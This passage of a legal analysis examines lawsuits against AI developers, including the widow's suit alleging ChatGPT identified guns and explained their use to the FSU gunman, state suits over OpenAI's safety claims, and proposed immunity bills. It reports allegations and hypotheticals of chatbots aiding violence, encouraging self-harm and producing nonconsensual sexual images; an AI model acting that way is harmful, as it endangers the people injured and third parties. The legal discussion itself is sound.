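The AI lawsuit whose facts most resemble Sandy Hook concerns a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which two people died. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in May 2026. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that he talked to ChatGPT for months, that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert a human. According to PBS's account of the suit, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, he also asked when the student union was busiest. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August, as Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*.

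As in *Soto*, the victims were not injured as customers of the company. But Joshi's main claims are negligence and product liability, and her marketing allegations are nearly the opposite of the Sandy Hook families'. She accuses OpenAI of minimizing or misrepresenting ChatGPT's dangers to get it to market quickly. She also could not have copied the families' claim, because Florida's unfair-practices law excludes claims for personal injury or death.

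Joshi expected OpenAI to invoke Section 230 and argued against it preemptively. She says that ChatGPT converses with its users instead of storing what other people post, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating the information. The reported arguments have been about issues other than Section 230. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, and Joshi replied that free speech does not excuse the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court seems not to have ruled on the motion to dismiss by early December 2026.

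OpenAI's argument about what it could have known is weaker than Remington's in one respect, because Remington had no contact with Lanza, while Ikner was allegedly typing messages into OpenAI's system until shortly before the attack. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) lists negligent entrustment among Joshi's claims, and those messages may be why she included it. The same claim failed in *Soto* because there was no such warning.

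It is much less clear that Ikner's messages should have alarmed anyone. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) points out that someone afraid of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one. It also questions whether the outcome would have been different if Ikner had looked for the information elsewhere. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". Even if ChatGPT had urged Ikner on, the case would still differ from *Soto*, where the alleged encouragement was in the advertising.

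### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's own suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is closer to *Soto* in its legal basis because it relies on an unfair-practices law and blames the company's public statements for violence. The attorney general's complaint alleges that because of OpenAI's "misrepresentations about ChatGPT" and its careless release of the product, "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". The attorney general also accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing its risks.

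This is still a theory of deceptive marketing. To connect it to a shooting, Florida would have to explain how telling the public that ChatGPT was safe aided a gunman who wanted help with an attack. The false assurance might have led the public, or the government, to tolerate a dangerous product, but that is a much longer causal chain than the Sandy Hook families proposed. Florida may not need to prove that connection, since a state that seeks penalties or a court order usually does not have to show that a particular advertisement caused a particular injury. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

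On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They used the same outside lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. The states object to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and to assurances that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". The harms they describe include suicide, violence and bad tax advice.

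The charge about reliability could undermine a defense that has worked for OpenAI. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim partly because ChatGPT's disclaimers meant that no reasonable person would have taken its answer as fact. A company can't rely on such disclaimers as easily if it tells people in its advertising to trust the product.

No court appears to have ruled on the safety claims in any of the eight suits by early December. A win for the states would show that developers can be liable for what they say about their models, but it would leave open whether a stranger injured by a user can recover damages, which was the issue in *Soto*.

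### Two kinds of advertisement

If a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers and the chatbot encourages a fifteen-year-old to hurt himself, that is deceptive marketing. It injures the boy and his parents, and because the advertisement was addressed to them, they do not need to rely on *Soto* to establish that they may sue. Causation is also easier to prove than it was for the Sandy Hook families. A parent can testify to having read the claim and allowed the app because of it, and account records might show that the parent signed up after seeing the advertisement. The chat logs would show what the chatbot wrote to the boy.

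The case changes if the chatbot encourages the user to attack a classmate. The classmate never saw the advertisement, and *Soto* left open whether a bystander can sue over deceptive marketing. The classmate could argue that a false promise of safety led the attacker to use an unsafe product, but *Soto* offers only limited support for that argument.

Suppose another company advertises its model as willing to do what others refuse, and a customer uses it to make fake nude pictures of a colleague. The advertisement is true, so the customer has nothing to complain about. The colleague is injured, and is in much the same position as the pedestrian in the Connecticut court's example of the reckless car commercial. In a state that reads its unfair-practices law as Connecticut does, the colleague would probably have a right to sue.

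The colleague would have more trouble showing that the advertisement was wrongful. Other models refuse many lawful requests, such as those for violent fiction or crude jokes, and a company could say it was appealing to customers who wanted those. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of gun advertising in Mexico's case. A plaintiff suing an AI company would want an advertisement as pointed as Remington's, such as one inviting users to undress people they know.

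The colleague could use chat logs to prove what the customer asked for and what the model produced, but would need evidence of why the customer chose this model to prove that the advertisement made a difference. A refused request on a rival service, followed the same day by a click on the advertisement and a new account, would be strong evidence, and companies often keep such records. The Sandy Hook families had no comparable evidence. The company's slogan would also help the colleague, because a company that has told the public that other models refuse such requests cannot easily argue that the customer would have got the pictures anyway. The company could still point to freely downloadable models with few safeguards.

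Elon Musk's xAI came fairly close to this kind of marketing in 2025, when it gave the image and video generator of its chatbot, Grok, a "spicy" setting that allowed sexual content. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexualized images of her that users had made with Grok. Ramakrishnan lists *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* among the first major batch of tort suits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like Grok. St. Clair resembles the colleague in the example, since her injury came from what other people did with the product. But her suit seems to focus on the images and Grok's design, not on xAI's marketing. A plaintiff bringing a claim modeled on *Soto* would have to show that xAI was encouraging users to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The word "spicy" isn't enough to show that, because it could equally describe lawful adult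 material.

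## Proposed immunity for AI developers and the claims it would leave open

Congress has not given AI developers anything like PLCAA, but since 2025 federal and state politicians have proposed several ways to protect them from liability. Suppose someone commits a crime with an AI system, and the victim sues the developer under a state's unfair-practices law for advertising that encouraged the crime. Whether the claim would survive depends on a few words in each proposal.

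### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill would make a developer "immune from civil liability for errors generated by an artificial intelligence product" when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a description of the product's training data, testing and limitations, along with the specification that sets its default behavior. The developer must also warn professionals about known failures. It would get no immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct.

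The bill would leave open nearly all claims by crime victims, because few criminals are professionals serving a client. It also preserves state claims based on "fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or conduct outside the scope of professional use".

The immunity matters more to a patient whose doctor relied on a diagnostic tool that the developer advertised as more accurate than it was. The patient could sue if the developer knew the claim was false. But unfair-practices laws, including CUTPA, often cover misleading statements that a company honestly believed, and the bill would probably bar suits over those. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and appears to have stayed there. Its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

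### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, dates from February 2026. It provides that the developer of a frontier model (one of the largest and most expensive to train) "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its test results.

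A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

Victims of such a disaster would probably lose their unfair-practices claim. The bill has no savings clause (a list of the laws or claims that stay in force), and the words "held liable" apply as naturally to claims under a consumer statute as to negligence claims. Their best hope would be the exception for recklessness, because a company that had advertised its model as a guide to forbidden chemistry would struggle to show it had not been reckless.

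The bill would not cover most crimes. If Adam Lanza had planned his attack with a chatbot, the families could still have sued its developer, because he killed fewer than 100 people, used an ordinary rifle and carried out the attack himself. The victims at Florida State University could also still sue under the bill.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Experts told Munis that it was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the state Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 after a series of extended deadlines. It appears to have gone no further.

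Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. The law requires the largest developers to disclose more about their safety practices and submit to outside audits. It does not give injured people a right to sue, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* points out, so they must rely on other laws.

### The White House framework

The proposal most like PLCAA is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a short list of recommendations to Congress. It recommends that states not be allowed to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The law firm Proskauer, in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, likens this to a liability shield but distinguishes it from Section 230, which covers only other people's content. The White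 House's shield might therefore protect a developer even when its own model wrote the harmful text.

The framework also asks Congress to preserve the states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including consumer protection laws. An unfair-practices law is an obvious example. The victim would rely on this recommendation, and the developer would rely on the one about third parties. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, considers the reach of the third-party recommendation unclear.

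The victim seems to have the better argument, because a claim modeled on *Soto* is about the company's own advertising. The developer could reply that it would in effect be paying for the criminal's act, because the damages would compensate for injuries he inflicted. Congress dealt with this overlap in PLCAA through an exception for a company's own violations, but the framework has none.

The word "penalize" is also ambiguous. It ordinarily suggests fines, and under that reading private suits could proceed. But the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about medical devices, that a state can impose requirements through damages suits as well as regulations, and developers would surely cite that reasoning. The savings language is similarly ambiguous, since a state's power "to enforce" its laws sounds more like a suit by the attorney general than one by a victim. The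 framework has no legal force, and Congress would have to resolve these questions in a bill.

### The House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) in June. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

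The victim's claim would easily survive. The draft preserves "any State law or regulation of general applicability" and state laws on what companies do once a model is deployed, including how they offer it to the public. Its definition of development covers training and testing before release and does not mention advertising. The victim could probably also sue for negligence, because the draft preserves common-law remedies. Those include product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

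The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that development and deployment can be hard to separate, as when a chatbot law requires a company to change how it trains its model. A suit for damages over an advertisement should not raise that problem, but a court order to retrain the model might.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas connected with catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The targets are safety statutes like those in California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The bill would preserve generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". CUTPA fits that description, so the marketing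 claim would survive under this bill too. Unlike the June draft, the bill does not expressly preserve common-law remedies, but a negligence suit would rarely impose a new duty in any of the three areas.

New York and other states wrote statutes that name the gun industry so that suits under them would clearly fit PLCAA's predicate exception. A similar statute about AI developers would instead fall outside the FRONTIER Act's clause for general laws, and could be preempted if it regulated, for example, what developers tell the public about catastrophic risks. An old consumer law that never mentions AI would be safer, except for protecting minors, where the bill lets states write AI-specific rules.

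LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were then negotiating a separate bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published its text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December.

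| Proposal | What it protects developers from | Conditions | What it saves | Crime victim's marketing claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Suits over errors in professional use | Published documentation; no recklessness or willful misconduct | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation, non-professional use | Almost always survives |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Liability for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms | Published safety protocol and report; no intent or recklessness | Nothing | Probably barred for those harms, otherwise unaffected |
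| White House framework | State penalties for other people's unlawful conduct | None | General laws, including consumer protection | Unclear |
| Great American AI Act draft | State laws on model development, for three years | None | General laws, common-law remedies, laws on deployment | Survives |
| FRONTIER Act | New state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | None | General laws that do not target AI developers; laws protecting minors | Survives |

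### Writing the answer into the statute

The Connecticut justices split over the word "applicable" because Congress had not made clear whether a general consumer law counted. Legislators drafting an AI immunity could prevent that dispute by specifying which laws the exception covers. To allow claims like the Sandy Hook families', they could write that the exception includes consumer-protection laws of general applicability. To block such claims, they could extend the immunity to suits under unfair-practices laws or limit the exception to statutes that expressly regulate AI.

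They would also have to decide who may sue, since a clause that preserves only enforcement by the state would not help a victim who wants damages. PLCAA's exception for defective products treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A similar rule on causation in an AI law could defeat most marketing claims by crime victims, even if the law expressly preserved claims under unfair-practices statutes.

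### The arguments over immunity

Supporters of federal preemption mostly argue for uniform rules. Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). This concern supports having one set of rules, but it does not show that those rules should excuse developers from paying damages, since a single federal liability standard would be just as uniform. The House sponsors also seem to accept some variation, because they would leave fifty states' consumer laws in place.

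Another argument for immunity is that the criminal should answer for the crime. Supporters of PLCAA said the same about gunmakers, and the White House's recommendation on third parties reflects it. The argument is most persuasive when a developer sold a general-purpose tool and had no sign of what the user intended, and less persuasive when the developer advertised the tool for that use.

Supporters also fear unpredictable costs. In its recommendations on protecting children, the White House urged Congress to avoid "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation". Some Silicon Valley investors argue that broad liability would discourage investment in AI, according to Digital Health Insights. This objection applies to an unfair-practices law, since a company can't easily predict what a jury will consider unfair.

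Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered developers near-total protection from suits over extreme events in exchange for "a very weak requirement". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on a company's state of mind, whereas SB 3444 would have required proof of intent or recklessness.

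The critics have the stronger case on SB 3444. The developer would write its own safety protocol, and the immunity would apply only to the worst disasters, which are the ones a developer most needs a reason to prevent. The RISE Act is easier to defend, because a doctor or lawyer uses the product on the client's behalf and has a professional duty to understand it.

Broad protection has also had little success in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts.

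### What marketing liability would deter

The House bills would leave plaintiffs several options, including marketing claims. Marketing claims would become the main option if Congress barred negligence and product liability suits over users' crimes but left consumer law in force, which is one way to read the White House framework.

The weakness of such a system is that marketing liability depends on what a company says. Remington could have avoided the Sandy Hook families' surviving claim by advertising the same rifle with pictures of target shooting. An AI company that advertises that its model will make sexual images could drop the advertising without changing the model. This would help if the advertising had attracted people who wanted to abuse the model, but it would not affect users who already knew what the model could do.

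Liability for deceptive marketing gives developers a better incentive. A company that wants to tell parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers has to make the claim true or risk a suit. It can also stop making the claim, or make it too vague to enforce, as the operator of Grindr did. But either choice could lose it customers if parents prefer products whose makers make enforceable safety claims.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If a state's unfair-practices law treated a false statement in the plan as deceptive, a developer could not avoid liability by staying silent about its safety practices. It would have to follow the plan or publish a more modest one, though the bill would let federal officials set minimum requirements.

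Defenders of marketing suits can reply that the suits also bring out internal documents and raise the cost of insurance. *Soto* offers some evidence of the first effect, since it brought out the Kollitides testimony and the gaming memo, but the public learned of them only in 2023, almost nine years after the families sued. Another defendant might settle on condition that everything stays secret.

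A suit over deceptive safety claims could reveal more about an AI developer than *Soto* did about Remington. To prove that a claim was false, the plaintiff would need to know how the model behaved in testing and what the company's staff knew about it. A suit over an advertisement that encouraged crime would depend more on marketing plans and sales data.

There is less evidence on insurance. Remington's insurers paid the families everything that was left under their policies, so other insurers have a reason to ask gun companies about their advertising. No study appears to have measured whether premiums rose or gun advertising changed as a result. Remington had no chance to change because it was already bankrupt. In principle, an AI developer's insurer would care about the model as well as the advertising, because the damages in a marketing case depend on how badly people are hurt. So it might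 charge a developer less if its model refuses dangerous requests, but only if it could measure the difference.

Some legislators would rather make developers liable for the models themselves. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems under federal law. In Illinois, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would set rules for similar suits over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties.
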